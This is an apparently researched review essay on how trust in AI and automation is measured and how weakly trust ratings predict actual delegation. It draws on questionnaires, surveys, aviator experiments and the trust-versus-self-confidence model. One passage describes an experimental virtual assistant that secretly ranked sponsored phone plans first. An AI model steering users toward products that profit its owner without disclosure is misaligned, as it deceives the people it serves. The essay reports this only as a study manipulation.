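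Even −.70 probably overstates how closely trust and distrust are related, because it combines answers about good and bad AI. The bad videos lowered trust and raised distrust for nearly everyone, which by itself produces a strong negative correlation. The published means and standard deviations imply a correlation of only about −.46 among people who watched the same video.

Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of the items could also explain why the answers split into two groups. All the distrust items are negative, and some people misread or skim negative statements, so the split could appear even if trust and distrust were the same thing. *Beyond Risk Reduction*, based on a large national survey in China, found a similar problem in a six-item questionnaire on general readiness to trust. A positive item about competence and a reverse-scored item about wariness were meant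 to measure the same thing, but people's answers to them barely agreed. Changing the checklist's "deceptive" to "honest" for half the participants would help test this explanation. If the wording caused the split, the rewritten item would group with the trust items.

McGrath and colleagues also found two dimensions in their data, but they still consider one average of all 12 items acceptable because its Cronbach's alpha was .94. Scharowski and colleagues strongly advise against using that average. Their position is stronger, because alpha can be high even when a scale contains two related groups of items. Reporting separate trust and distrust scores also requires no extra questions, since both come from the same 12 answers. Scharowski and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether distrust predicts delegation better than a lack of trust does.

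### Skewed answers, altered items and a shorter form

The checklist may also make people look more trusting than they are. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’*, found that the original version skews answers towards positive ratings. They counted at least 100 reports that had used it unaltered. This skew does little harm when researchers compare two robots using the same form, but it matters when they take a score above the midpoint of 4, such as 4.5, as proof that people trust a robot.

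The order of the items may contribute, because all five distrust statements come before the seven positive ones. If people answer more carelessly or more generously as they go on, that change will look like a difference between distrust and trust. Shuffling the items for each participant would remove that risk.

Shuffling is one of many changes researchers make, and most don't check the effects. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications alter the validated questionnaires they use. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which examines changes to the checklist, warns that altering parts of a validated survey can easily undermine its validation. Even replacing "system" with "AI" could matter, because people judge a technology differently depending on what it is called.

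The item "I am familiar with the system" seems to add little in any version. In McGrath and colleagues' studies, its correlation with the rest of the checklist was only .33 to .39, the lowest of the 12 items. This makes sense, since people can be very familiar with a system that often fails.

McGrath and colleagues also made a three-item version, which asks whether people are confident in the AI, find it reliable and can trust it. They tested both versions with descriptions of a virtual assistant that had helped someone choose a phone plan:

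| Assistant's past performance | Full checklist | Three items |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 3.45 | 2.66 |
| Good | 5.05 | 5.22 |

The short version separates the two assistants more clearly, by 2.56 points compared with 1.60 for the full checklist. The full checklist may have scored the poor assistant higher because a plan with bad reception suggests incompetence rather than deceit. People could therefore rate the assistant low on deception, which raises the overall score because that item is reverse-scored. Scores from the two versions are not interchangeable, and a researcher who switched versions mid-project could mistake the effect of the switch for a change in trust.

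Both versions strongly predicted what people said they would do. With trust included, McGrath and colleagues' models explained between 70 and 88 per cent of the variation in intentions. These figures call for caution because participants answered the trust and intention questions in one sitting, on similar seven-point scales, about an AI they had only read about. The intention items also asked whether participants would follow the system's recommendation. They therefore measured intended adoption, and are weak evidence of whether people would let the AI choose the phone plan and sign the contract.

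### When to ask, and how often

People who already know how a task turned out may rate the result instead of the AI. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people did 40 trials of a memory test in which they had to recognise an image they had seen earlier. They made a first choice, received an automated recommendation, made a final choice and then rated their trust. Outcome bias (judging something by how things turned out) and the contrast effect (judging it against what came just before) both affected how much the ratings moved.

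Suppose an AI recommends the wrong image twice. The participant ignores the first recommendation and gets the answer right, then follows the second and gets the answer wrong. The AI made the same error both times, but a participant with outcome bias, who judges the AI by the result, will lose more trust after the second. Trust ratings in such an experiment therefore partly reflect the participant's own decisions.

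Researchers can avoid this by asking before they reveal the result, but they then miss how people respond to success and failure, which is often what they want to study. Asking before and after may be worth the extra time.

Giving the full checklist after each of 40 trials would require 480 answers, compared with 120 for the three-item version and 40 for a single question. Researchers therefore usually give the checklist only at the end of a block or of the whole task, so one score has to summarize the entire period. For frequent measurement, Kohn and colleagues describe a method in which participants report only whether their trust has gone up, gone down or stayed the same. This interrupts them very little, but it doesn't measure how much their trust changed. Someone who reports two rises and one fall may trust the AI less than at the start if the fall was large.

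Repeated questions may also change the behaviour that researchers want to explain. In Okamura and Yamada's drone experiment, a warning sign or a sound prompted people to reconsider a mode they had been choosing out of habit. A question about trust before each choice could do the same. Researchers can test for this by adding a second group that makes the same choices without the questions.

### Using automation scales for language models

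The checklist suits a language model better in some ways than it suited the machines of the 1990s, such as pump controllers, which could hardly be underhanded. A chatbot can mislead people in fluent prose, and an assistant can favour products that earn its owner money. McGrath and colleagues tested a virtual assistant that listed sponsored phone plans first without saying so. It scored 2.83 on the checklist, compared with 5.09 for an assistant that ranked plans by quality.

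Their three-item version detected the difference between a fair and an unfair assistant (5.30 against 2.92), even though it leaves out every item about integrity, which looks like a serious gap for such systems. However, a designer can't tell from a low score whether people find the assistant incompetent or dishonest, and the two problems have different remedies.

A harder problem is that when people give one rating for "the AI", they have to treat it as doing one job. Scharowski and colleagues argue that people can reasonably have both high trust and high distrust in a general-purpose model because it is good at some tasks and bad at others. Separate scores for trust and distrust are better than one score here, but they don't show which tasks a person trusts the model with. Researchers could learn that by asking about each task separately.

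The validation studies also used situations quite unlike delegating to an AI agent. Participants in Scharowski and colleagues' study watched videos of a chatbot answering simple questions, and those in McGrath and colleagues' studies read short descriptions. None of them gave an AI a task and waited for the result. The studies passed a fairly easy test by showing that checklist scores can distinguish good AI from bad AI when the difference is obvious.

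### From "human only" to "AI only"

Some researchers skip trust and ask how much of a task people would hand over. An early and influential scale comes from Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*. It has four points:

1. **Human only:** the person does the task without AI.
2. **Human leads:** the AI offers help when appropriate.
3. **AI leads:** the AI does the task and asks the person for suggestions or confirmation.
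4. **AI only:** the AI decides and acts with no human involvement.

Lubars and Tan collected 1,000 responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept 992. Each covered one of 100 tasks, from cleaning the house to diagnosing cancer. Half were about AI help with a task the respondent would do personally, and half were about a task they would ask someone else to do. Respondents also rated the task's difficulty and risk, their trust in the AI and, for personal tasks, their motivation.

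The most common answer was that the human should lead and the AI should help, and few people chose "AI only". The average rating was 3.0 for scheduling an important business meeting, 2.4 for diagnosing flu, 1.8 for reading bedtime stories to one's child and 1.4 for explaining a cancer diagnosis to a patient. People's belief in the AI's ability best predicted their answers, with correlations of .52 for personal tasks and .59 for the others.

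Lubars and Tan also report that none of the 100 tasks had an overall preference for full automation, which they define as an average of 3.5 or more. This is a very strict test with about five responses per task. If four people chose "AI only" and the fifth chose "human only", the average would be 3.4, below the cutoff. Respondents also disagreed a lot, which averages can hide. Agreement was .06 for personal tasks and .17 for the others, on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. Cleaning the house was among the most contentious tasks. The averages for single tasks are therefore rough, but the general preference for human leadership is based on all 992 responses.

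These people were imagining AI in 2019. Between April and July 2026, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* surveyed 289 adults in the United States, all of whom had used AI. Each saw one task from each of nine areas of life, out of 45 tasks in total, which gave 2,601 answers. For the main question, participants supposed that an AI could do the whole task and rated how much of it they would want the AI to do, choosing from none (0), a little, a moderate amount, a lot, and the entire amount (4).

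| Area | None | The entire amount | Average (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 10.4% | 21.1% | 2.40 |
| Personal finance | 18.7% | 17.0% | 2.07 |
| Mental health and emotional support | 31.8% | 10.0% | 1.51 |
| All nine areas | 16.0% | 15.0% | 2.06 |

People may have become more willing to delegate since 2019, but comparing the 15 per cent with the few who chose "AI only" that year can't establish it. The surveys used different tasks and options. The 2026 respondents all had experience with AI, and 62 per cent felt positive about it. They also had to assume that the AI was capable, which removes one of the main reasons to refuse.

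Trust was again the strongest predictor. A one-point increase in trust in the agent, on a five-point scale, was associated with an increase of 0.47 in the amount people would delegate. This figure combines differences between people with differences between tasks rated by the same person. People also wanted to delegate more if they expected to save money or had already used AI for the task, and less if they feared that life would become less fulfilling. General attitude to AI did not detectably improve the prediction once the model included trust in the specific agent, which is another reason not to substitute one measure for the other.

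How much people would delegate does not show how much say they want to keep. The survey therefore had separate questions about how far the AI should lead and how much collaboration the task needed. Desired collaboration had no detectable association with the amount delegated after adjustment for the other factors. One respondent wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but ask for approval before confirming any. This preference could count as "a lot" on the five-point scale and as "AI leads" on Lubars and Tan's scale.

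The paper presents this arrangement, in which the AI does much of the work and a person makes the final decision, as a common preference. Its evidence for this is weaker than its evidence on how much people want the AI to do. When people described in their own words how the AI should do the task, 48 per cent asked it to act for them and 66 per cent asked for help or collaboration, with some asking for both. Only 8.8 per cent explicitly mentioned approving, reviewing or overriding its work. More might have done so if the question had prompted them, but people who wanted no AI at all were not asked the question.

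### How far to believe a stated preference

Asking people is sometimes the only way to study their willingness to delegate. No ethics board would let experimenters hand a distressed person to an untested AI to see whether the person objects, and a laboratory can't stage 45 everyday tasks for each participant. A survey can also cover agents that do not exist yet. Survey answers do not depend on the default setting of a dial or a charge per step, both of which can distort behavioural measures. People can also give their reasons, so a researcher can distinguish Priya, who writes to her friends herself because she likes it, from someone who does so because they think the AI writes badly.

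Survey respondents face no consequences for their answers. When the 2026 survey asked people what one-time payment they would make for an AI to do a task, the median answer was $10, but one person answered $200,000. Few people would give such an extreme answer about how much of a task to delegate, partly because the scale stops at "the entire amount", but they can just as easily answer carelessly or say what sounds sensible.

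Respondents also have to imagine the AI. One may picture a chatbot that invents facts and another a flawless assistant, so they will give different answers even if they would treat the same agent identically. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* acknowledges that preferences may change once people experience real errors and benefits. McGrath and colleagues similarly note that social pressure or the difficulty of an action may keep people from acting on their intentions.

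Differences in stated willingness between tasks are probably more reliable than the absolute levels. If a respondent exaggerates their willingness equally for travel and for emotional support, the difference between the two answers is still correct. But the exaggeration may be unequal. In Hüholt and Szech's donation experiment, making the choice hypothetical lowered delegation to the AI and raised delegation to the human, which changed the difference between them as well as the levels.

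Researchers can make stated preferences more believable by describing a specific agent, including its error rate, the consequences of a mistake and whether the person can check its work. For tasks that are safe to carry out, they can also use the random draw from the paid experiments. Respondents would answer for all nine tasks, knowing that an agent would then do as much of one randomly chosen task as they had asked it to.

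## How closely trust ratings match delegation

Few experiments actually hand over the control that participants say they would delegate, so it matters whether trust ratings can substitute for measures of behaviour. The best-known evidence that they can comes from two experiments that Muir and Moray published in 1996. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant, where they could control a pump by hand or leave it to the automation, and rated how much they trusted the automation. Muir and Moray concluded that operators used automation they trusted and rejected automation they distrusted.

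In the second experiment, trust and use of the automation correlated at .71. With a correlation that high, roughly 75 per cent of people with above-average trust also make above-average use of the automation, compared with 50 per cent if the two are unrelated. But the figure comes from only six people, so it would have to exceed about .81 to be statistically significant, and the true value could be anywhere from slightly negative to almost perfect.

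A second correlation from the same article, also from six people, was −.16. Both correlations appear in a table in Patton's 2023 doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, whose first chapter reviews how closely trust ratings match behaviour. Patton and Wickens published a version of the review in 2024.

### A weak correlation across people

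Patton searched Google Scholar, the journal *Human Factors* and the proceedings of the main annual human factors conference. The review included peer-reviewed articles that measured trust with a questionnaire and separately recorded whether people switched the automation on or agreed with it. Patton left out articles that reported only how accurate people were, because accuracy does not measure how often they used the automation. Fourteen articles on trust and use in general met these criteria, along with four that varied workload and six that varied the automation's reliability.

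The average correlation between trust and behaviour was .15. Trust therefore accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in behaviour, and about 55 per cent of people with above-average trust would use the automation more than average. The figure of .15 matches the simple average of the 25 correlations in the dissertation's table, although the dissertation describes it as a weighted average. Giving larger samples more weight raises it only slightly, to .16 or .17.

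The average does, however, combine several kinds of behaviour. Sorting the table by what the researchers recorded gives a more detailed picture:

| Behaviour | Correlations | Simple average with trust | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the automation | 6 | .07 | −.23 to .71 |
| Compliance (agreeing with it, often with an alarm) | 10 | .13 | −.22 to .45 |
| Reliance (often accepting that all is well when it raises no alarm) | 9 | .21 | .11 to .47 |

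Of these measures, use of the automation is the closest to delegation, and it has the lowest average correlation with trust. This average is also the least certain, because its six correlations come from three articles with at most 89 people in total. Eight of the 25 correlations are negative, so in those samples people who trusted the automation more used it or agreed with it slightly less.

The 25 correlations are not independent. Eleven come from two articles, one of which reports two correlations based on 360 people and three based on groups of 120, who appear to be the same 360 people divided into three. Missing results may also push the average up. Patton notes that one article gave a figure for the significant correlation between trust and reliance but not for the nonsignificant one between trust and compliance.

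Patton suggests that watching the automation may be a better behavioural measure of trust than using it. People who trusted the automation more tended to watch it less (three correlations averaged −.31), but these correlations come from only two articles, with 35 and 6 people. In another article, participants could click to see more information before accepting or rejecting the automation's suggestion, and those who trusted it more clicked more often (r = .35). Patton set this result aside because clicking takes more effort than glancing.

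The workload studies in the same review further weaken the case for using how much people watch the automation as a measure of trust. In one study, people looked at the automated task less when their workload rose, although their trust did not change. In another, they looked less even though their trust fell. Busy people have less time to watch the automation, regardless of how much they trust it.

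Trust and use matched better when experimenters varied the automation's reliability. Both generally rose as reliability rose. These results compare conditions, so they don't contradict the weak correlation across people. If everyone trusts and uses a good system more than a bad one, average trust and average use will both be higher for the good system, even if trust ratings don't predict which people use either system most.

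### Seventeen aviators and four tasks

Most of the studies in the review recorded agreement with automation that was always running. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) recorded delegation separately from other kinds of use. Seventeen US Army aviators, with an average of nearly 2,200 flight hours, each did four trials of about five minutes on a computer test that imitates the demands of flying. They had to track a target with a joystick, manage resources, deal with communications and monitor systems at the same time.

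The aviators could switch automation on or off for any task at any time. The experimenters set its reliability at 70 per cent in two trials and 90 per cent in the other two. If an aviator's performance on a task fell below a threshold, a prompt to use the automation appeared on the screen.

Ranes and colleagues counted switching the automation on as delegation if the aviator did it without a prompt, and as compliance if the aviator did it after a prompt. They also recorded the total time the automation was on, which they called reliance. Before the trials, the aviators filled in a six-item questionnaire about their general readiness to trust automation. After each trial, they filled in the twelve-item checklist about the automation they had just used.

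Aviators who were readier to trust automation in general also gave this automation higher ratings (p = .047). Neither questionnaire predicted what they did with it:

| Behaviour | Trait trust | State trust |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | p = .738 | p = .990 |
| Compliance | p = .716 | p = .386 |
| Time in automation | p > .48 | p > .48 |

What did predict delegation was the task. The 17 aviators had 68 opportunities to delegate each task, one per trial:

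| Task | Trials with delegation | Share of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Resource management | 59 | 87% |
| Tracking | 51 | 75% |
| Communications | 25 | 37% |
| System monitoring | 24 | 35% |

The type of task accounts for about a fifth of the variation in whether an aviator delegated, roughly ten times as much as trust would at Patton's average correlation. Ranes and colleagues suggest that resource management and tracking lend themselves to delegation because they need continuous attention and the other two tasks do not.

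Higher workload predicted compliance with prompts. The average workload rating was 20.8 when aviators followed a prompt and 15.9 when they did not. An aviator who accepts help because other tasks need attention may not trust the automation any more than one who declines it.

Ranes and colleagues conclude that there is a gap between belief and behaviour, and that questionnaires alone are not enough to predict how aviators will use automation. The second conclusion is safer than the first because the study had only 17 participants. In a sample that small, a correlation has to exceed about .48 to reach significance. The study would fail to detect a true correlation of .15 between trait trust and delegation about nine times in ten, and one of .50 almost half the time. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of .15 would require about 350 people.

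The study was somewhat more likely to detect a link between delegation and state trust, because each aviator rated state trust four times. But four ratings from one person provide less information than one rating from each of four people, because someone who gives one high rating tends to give more. Ranes and colleagues also appear not to have separated differences between aviators from changes within each aviator, so their result does not rule out a link at either level.

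The checklist was also poorly matched to the behaviour, because each aviator gave only one score per trial to cover four kinds of automation. Suppose an aviator trusted the automation to track a target but not to handle communications, and delegated only the tracking. Their trust would match their behaviour, but a single score could not explain why they delegated one task and not the other. Asking one question about each task would have been a fairer test and would have taken less time than the checklist.

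The measure of delegation also seems to have been coarse. The counts for each task add up to 68, which suggests that each trial counted once, regardless of how often or how long the aviator delegated. If so, an aviator who switched tracking to automatic at the start and left it there would be counted the same as one who tried the automation for a few seconds and switched it off.

Time in automation does reflect such differences, but it is also biased. The automation stayed on longer when aviators had delegated than when they had followed a prompt, which Ranes and colleagues attribute to the aviators' sense of control. But an aviator can delegate in the first second of a trial, whereas a prompt appears only after performance has dropped. If the prompt comes halfway through a five-minute trial, the automation can be on for at most two and a half minutes. Comparing the share of the remaining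 time that the automation stayed on would remove this bias.

The aviators used the automation about equally at 70 and 90 per cent reliability. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both levels may have seemed good enough to busy people. If so, differences in trust had little chance to affect delegation. A trial with automation that was right only 40 per cent of the time might have shown that trust affects delegation once it falls low enough.

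### A closer match when people state what they would do

Chiatti and colleagues found a much stronger relationship in their study of AI answers about videos, which they presented in October 2026. The participants were 56 unpaid students at the Politecnico di Milano, mostly in computer science and engineering, who each did seven trials (392 in total).

In each trial, participants watched a video of everyday activities and answered a question about the order of events, such as what a person did after holding a blanket. They then saw an answer that the researchers presented as an AI's. For some participants it came from an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and for others it was the correct answer from the dataset. Some later participants saw deliberate errors. After evaluating the answer, participants rated their trust from 0 to 4. They also said whether, if they needed a summary of a similar video,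 they would reject the AI's help, check its work or delegate fully.

When a participant's trust was one point above their own average, their odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times as high (odds ratio 14.97, 95 per cent confidence interval 7.14 to 31.37). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An extra point of trust would raise a participant's chance of delegating fully from 1 per cent to 13 per cent, or from 10 per cent to 62 per cent.

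Most people still kept some control when their trust was high:

| Trust rating | Reject | Use and check | Delegate fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 30 | 20 | 1 |
| 2 | 56 | 64 | 2 |
| 3 | 26 | 109 | 18 |
| 4 | 0 | 37 | 27 |

Chiatti and colleagues count ratings of 3 and 4 as high trust. By that definition, participants kept control in 172 of 217 high-trust trials, or 79.3 per cent. That figure combines 26 trials in which they rejected the AI with 146 in which they chose to check its work. They delegated fully in the other 45 trials, so they wanted the AI's help, with or without checking, in 191 of the 217, or 88 per cent.

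The table also shows that participants rarely delegated fully without some trust, but that high trust did not reliably predict full delegation. They delegated fully in only 3 of the 175 trials with ratings of 2 or less, and in less than half of the trials with the highest rating. A designer could therefore use trust ratings more reliably to identify people who would not hand over the whole task than to identify those who would.

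An odds ratio of 15 also looks larger beside Patton's .15 than it should. The statistical model gives each participant their own baseline, and these baselines differ enormously. Many participants almost always make the same choice, so an extra point of trust hardly changes what they do. A standard approximation converts the coefficient for a single person into an average for the whole group, using the variance of the baselines, 19.08:

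average coefficient = 2.71 / √(1 + 0.346 × 19.08) = 0.98

average odds ratio = e^0.98 ≈ 2.7

This makes it easier to compare the result with that of Biswas and colleagues, whose participants could let an AI answer for them. In their model, which had no separate baselines, the odds of delegating rose by a factor of about 1.6 when belief in the AI's accuracy rose by a quarter of the scale, the same fraction as one point out of four. The figure of 2.7 is much closer to 1.6 than 15 is, although trust and belief in the AI's accuracy are different questions.

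The size of the estimate is uncertain for other reasons too. Participants chose full delegation only 48 times. Half of the participants also saw an editable diagram of the events in the video, and in the same model the diagram had an odds ratio of 81, with a confidence interval from 21 to 313. Chiatti and colleagues treat that result as exploratory because the groups were small and uneven. Estimates this large often mean that there is too little data to separate the effects of the variables in the model, so the direction of the trust result is more believable than its exact size.

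One finding suggests that intended delegation can change even when trust does not. After adjustment for trust, the odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation rose by a factor of 1.22 with each trial, or about 3.3 from the first trial to the seventh. Trust did not rise over the session. Participants may have become used to the AI or tired of checking, and Chiatti and colleagues cannot tell which. They propose recording how people hand over, check and take back parts of a task as they work.

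### People, moments and different questions

Both sets of results could be right if people differ in how they use the trust scale or in how much they like to keep control. Suppose two operators each have three sessions with the same robot, rate their trust from 1 to 7, and can hand over up to ten tasks in each session:

| Operator | Trust ratings | Tasks delegated |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious about rating, unsure of own skill | 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7 |
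| Generous about rating, sure of own skill | 5, 6, 7 | 2, 3, 4 |

For each operator, every extra point of trust goes with one more delegated task, so trust and delegation correlate perfectly. But the operator with the higher average trust delegates less, and pooling all six sessions without separating the operators gives a correlation of −.54. The weak correlations across people in Patton's review are therefore compatible with trust strongly affecting what each person does from one moment to the next.

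The level of analysis cannot be the main reason why the strong result from Chiatti and colleagues differs from those of the other studies, because trust matched the choice of delegation both within participants and between them. The relationship was just as strong when they compared participants with one another. A participant whose average trust was one point higher had odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation about 80 times as high (or about 5 times, by the same approximation).

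A more likely reason is that participants only stated what they would do, with nothing at stake. Other stated measures also correlate with trust. In the survey by Lubars and Tan, people's belief in the AI's ability correlated at .52 with how much they would delegate for personal tasks. Trust and intended delegation also correlated at .52 across the 392 video trials. In both cases, people answered two questions about the same AI within moments, and anyone who wants to sound consistent will give answers that agree.

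Chiatti and colleagues asked for the trust rating immediately before the choice, so trust had no time to change between the two. But someone who has just rated their trust "very high" may feel odd about rejecting the AI a few seconds later. They also asked for a trust rating at the start of each trial. Predicting the choice from that earlier rating would be a stricter test, although participants could have had good reason to change their trust after seeing the AI's answer. Asking half of the participants to choose before rating their trust would show how much the order matters.

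In a set of investment experiments by Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, trust was associated with what people said they wanted but not with what they did. *Ненавидите нейросети?* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the work, describes three experiments with more than 1,250 people in all. Participants first said whether they would prefer financial advice from a person or an AI, and most chose a person. They then decided how to invest, received advice from a randomly assigned person or AI, and could change their decision, with real money at stake.

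Musso and Kappes (2023) describe what were probably the first two experiments, in which 138 people played 32 rounds of an investment game and 578 people played 26. Participants followed the AI's advice about as much as human advice. In the experiment that examined trust, those who trusted AI less were more likely to say they wanted a human adviser, but the AI influenced them no less than it influenced the others.

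These experiments measured whether people adopted an AI's suggestions, and someone who distrusts AI in general might reasonably follow a good suggestion. The result does not show that the same person would let the AI invest their money without seeing its choices first, a decision in which trust might matter more.

### How noisy measures hide a real relationship

Random error in either measure makes a correlation look weaker than it is. If a participant's trust rating depends partly on their mood, and their delegation partly on an unlucky run of hard trials, these accidents blur the relationship between what they think and what they usually do. Psychologists call this attenuation, and a simple formula describes it:

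observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of trust measure × reliability of behaviour measure)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects stable differences between people. Suppose the true correlation is 0.50, the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.80 and the behavioural measure has a reliability of 0.50. The researcher would on average observe:

0.50 × √(0.80 × 0.50) = 0.32

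Delegation can easily have a low reliability, because researchers often record only a few choices per person. One choice might depend mostly on what happened just before it. Averaging more choices cancels out some of these accidents. If a single choice has a reliability of 0.20, a standard formula for combining repeated measurements gives the following:

| Choices per person | Reliability of average | Observed correlation |
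|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The true correlation is 0.50 in every row, so trust matters equally in each experiment. Even so, a researcher who recorded one choice per person would probably call the relationship weak, and one who recorded 16 would call it moderate. The calculation assumes the choices are comparable. Adding 15 choices about a different kind of task would not help much if people delegate the two kinds of task for different reasons.

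The formula can also estimate the true correlation from the observed one. If the studies in Patton's review had reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.50, the average correlation of .15 would correspond to a true correlation of about .24. For the true correlation to be .50, the two reliabilities would have to multiply to 0.09, for example 0.30 each. Published trust questionnaires score much higher than 0.30 on the usual index of reliability, so nearly all of the error would have to come from the behaviour. Random error probably explains some of the gap between ratings and behaviour, but probably not most of it.

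Researchers should be cautious about correcting their own correlations this way. The reliability of a behavioural measure is seldom reported, so it often has to be guessed, and a low guess can make almost any weak correlation look strong. A lack of variation, like that in Chiou and colleagues' trust ratings, can also hide a relationship, and the formula corrects for this only if the reliabilities come from the same group of people.

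The formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated, which is plausible for a questionnaire and a log of button presses but much less plausible for two questions on the same page. A participant in a good mood may rate the AI generously and also say they would delegate to it. This shared error raises the correlation, and the formula would raise it further when it should be lowered. The aviators' questionnaires and logs had mostly separate errors, which would make the relationship between them look weaker than it is, while the students' two answers probably shared some error, which would make their relationship look stronger than it is.

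### When trust follows delegation

Even a strong correlation does not establish that trust leads people to delegate. Patton cites Sheridan's 1989 argument that depending on automation raises trust because people want to trust what they depend on. Delegating also gives people evidence about how well the automation performs, which they don't get if they always keep control. For example, an operator who lets a robot drive ten times and sees it arrive nine times has a reason to trust it.

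Suppose two operators start with the same trust in a robot, and the first delegates to it only because their wrist hurts. By the end of the session, the first has delegated a lot and come to trust the robot, while the second has done neither. Trust ratings collected then would correlate with delegation. But raising the second operator's trust might not make them delegate more, because trust didn't cause the difference in how much the two delegated.

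The amount of control an AI partner has can affect how much people trust it. In the path-following experiment described earlier, operators trusted the robot more when the experimenters gave it more control. This may have been because the robot's help made the path easier to follow. If so, operators would have trusted an unhelpful robot less, even if it had the same amount of control.

Delegating can also lower trust, because people see the automation's errors as well as its successes. If most people who delegate are disappointed, those who delegated most will give the lowest trust ratings at the end of the experiment. This could hide a tendency for trusting people to delegate more, and it may explain some of the negative correlations in Patton's review.

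In the Army study, Ranes and colleagues matched each checklist score to the aviator's behaviour in the same trial, but the aviators filled in the checklist after the trial. The score therefore partly reflects what the automation did once they had switched it on. Only the general questionnaire came before the behaviour it was meant to predict.

Experiments that vary reliability partly solve this problem because the experimenter controls what changes. Patton cites three articles reporting that trust mediates the effect of reliability on use, meaning that more reliable automation raises trust, which then increases use. The evidence that reliability raises trust is fairly secure if the experimenter assigns reliability at random. The evidence that trust increases use is less secure because the experimenter doesn't assign trust. People who noticed that the automation had improved might have trusted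 it more and used it more without one causing the other.

Researchers could give two groups different real examples of the same AI's past work, one set with mostly successes and the other with mostly failures. Both groups would then do the same task with that AI and could delegate from the first trial. If the group shown mostly successes trusts the AI more and delegates more before anyone has seen a new result, experience of delegating to it cannot explain the difference.

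A simpler step is to use existing data and pair each trust rating with the next opportunity to delegate. In the Army study, pairing the checklist after one trial with delegation in the next would give three pairs per aviator for each task. That is too few for a firm conclusion with 17 people, but each rating would come before the choice it is paired with.

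## Why people with equal trust delegate different amounts

Even a well-timed trust rating measures only one factor in the decision to delegate. People can also consider how well they would do the task themselves, how tiring it would be and what consequences a mistake would have. Two people who trust an AI partner equally may therefore delegate very different amounts, and one person may delegate much more of one task than of another.

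### Trust compared with self-confidence

Lee and Moray's influential account of these differences is that operators use automation when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence. In their 1994 article, they based this account on a simulated pasteurisation plant with three automatic controllers.

Lee's 1992 dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, which has the same title as the 1994 article, described four experiments with the plant. Operators rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in controlling the plant by hand. A statistical model based on these ratings and each operator's own bias explained 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variation in how much operators used the three controllers.

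Those percentages exaggerate what the two ratings explain. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) reports that the 1994 model also included the operator's previous use of automatic control. Someone who always leaves the automation on is easy to predict from their history, whatever ratings they give. The biases were still informative, because Lee found that they matched operators' general attitudes towards automation.

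Operators seldom used automatic control for only part of a trial. As trust overtook self-confidence, they tended to move from almost entirely manual to almost entirely automatic control. An S-shaped curve describes this:

chance of automatic control = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(D − b)))

Here D is trust minus self-confidence, k sets how steep the curve is, and b is the value of D at which automatic and manual control are equally likely. Gao and Lee fitted the curve to simulated operators and obtained 5.13 for k and −0.09 for b. With trust and self-confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, those values give very different predictions for two operators with equal trust:

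| Operator | Trust | Self-confidence | D | Chance of automatic control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure of own skill | 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.2 | 82% |
| Sure of own skill | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 36% |

Two operators can also delegate different amounts when their ratings of trust and self-confidence are both the same. In Gao and Lee's simulation, operators change modes only when the difference between trust and self-confidence passes a threshold, and a threshold of 0.27 worked well. Suppose two operators both have trust of 0.6 and self-confidence of 0.5, but one is using automatic control and the other is working by hand. The difference of 0.1 is too small to make either of them switch, so they will continue to delegate different amounts.

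The simulation accounted for 74 to 79 per cent of the variation in the behaviour of 24 real operators. Gao and Lee adjusted several settings to fit the same data, so this is weaker evidence for the simulation than an equally close match to new data would be. Every trial also began in automatic mode, so the data cannot show how much control the operators would have handed over from a manual start.

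### What a difference score assumes

Subtracting self-confidence from trust gives the same score to someone who rates the automation 9 and themselves 8 as to someone who rates the automation 3 and themselves 2. It also assumes that one more point of trust has the same effect on delegation as one less point of self-confidence. There is no particular reason to expect this, especially if the trust score comes from a questionnaire and the self-confidence score from a single question.

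Researchers can test the assumption by entering the two ratings separately in a logistic regression. The regression predicts the log odds of delegating, which is the natural logarithm of the odds. With T for trust and S for self-confidence, the two versions are:

difference score: log odds = a + b(T − S)

separate ratings: log odds = a + bT − cS

The difference score is the special case in which b and c are equal. Using the two ratings separately provides a stronger test because it can also show that one of them has no effect. If self-confidence strongly affects delegation and trust doesn't, the difference score will still predict delegation because it contains self-confidence, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that trust matters.

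Patton raises a further problem, which is that a difference contains the random error of both ratings. If trust and self-confidence vary equally from person to person, the reliability of their difference is:

reliability of difference = (average reliability − correlation) / (1 − correlation)

If two ratings each have a reliability of 0.80 and correlate at 0.50, the difference between them has a reliability of only (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

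### Trucks and hostile ships

Patton tested Lee and Moray's account in three experiments. In all of them, the automation gave advice and left participants to act on it. Switching it on therefore meant asking for help, which is easier to agree to than letting a machine act alone. Participants could also switch it on and ignore its advice.

About 150 students took part in the warehouse experiment. They had to dispatch each truck within three seconds of it filling up while also matching package barcodes. An optional alert signaled when to dispatch, but it was wrong on 2 trucks out of 15. Patton made the barcodes easy or hard to tell apart. After trying each version with and without the alert, participants chose whether to have the alert for the next block.

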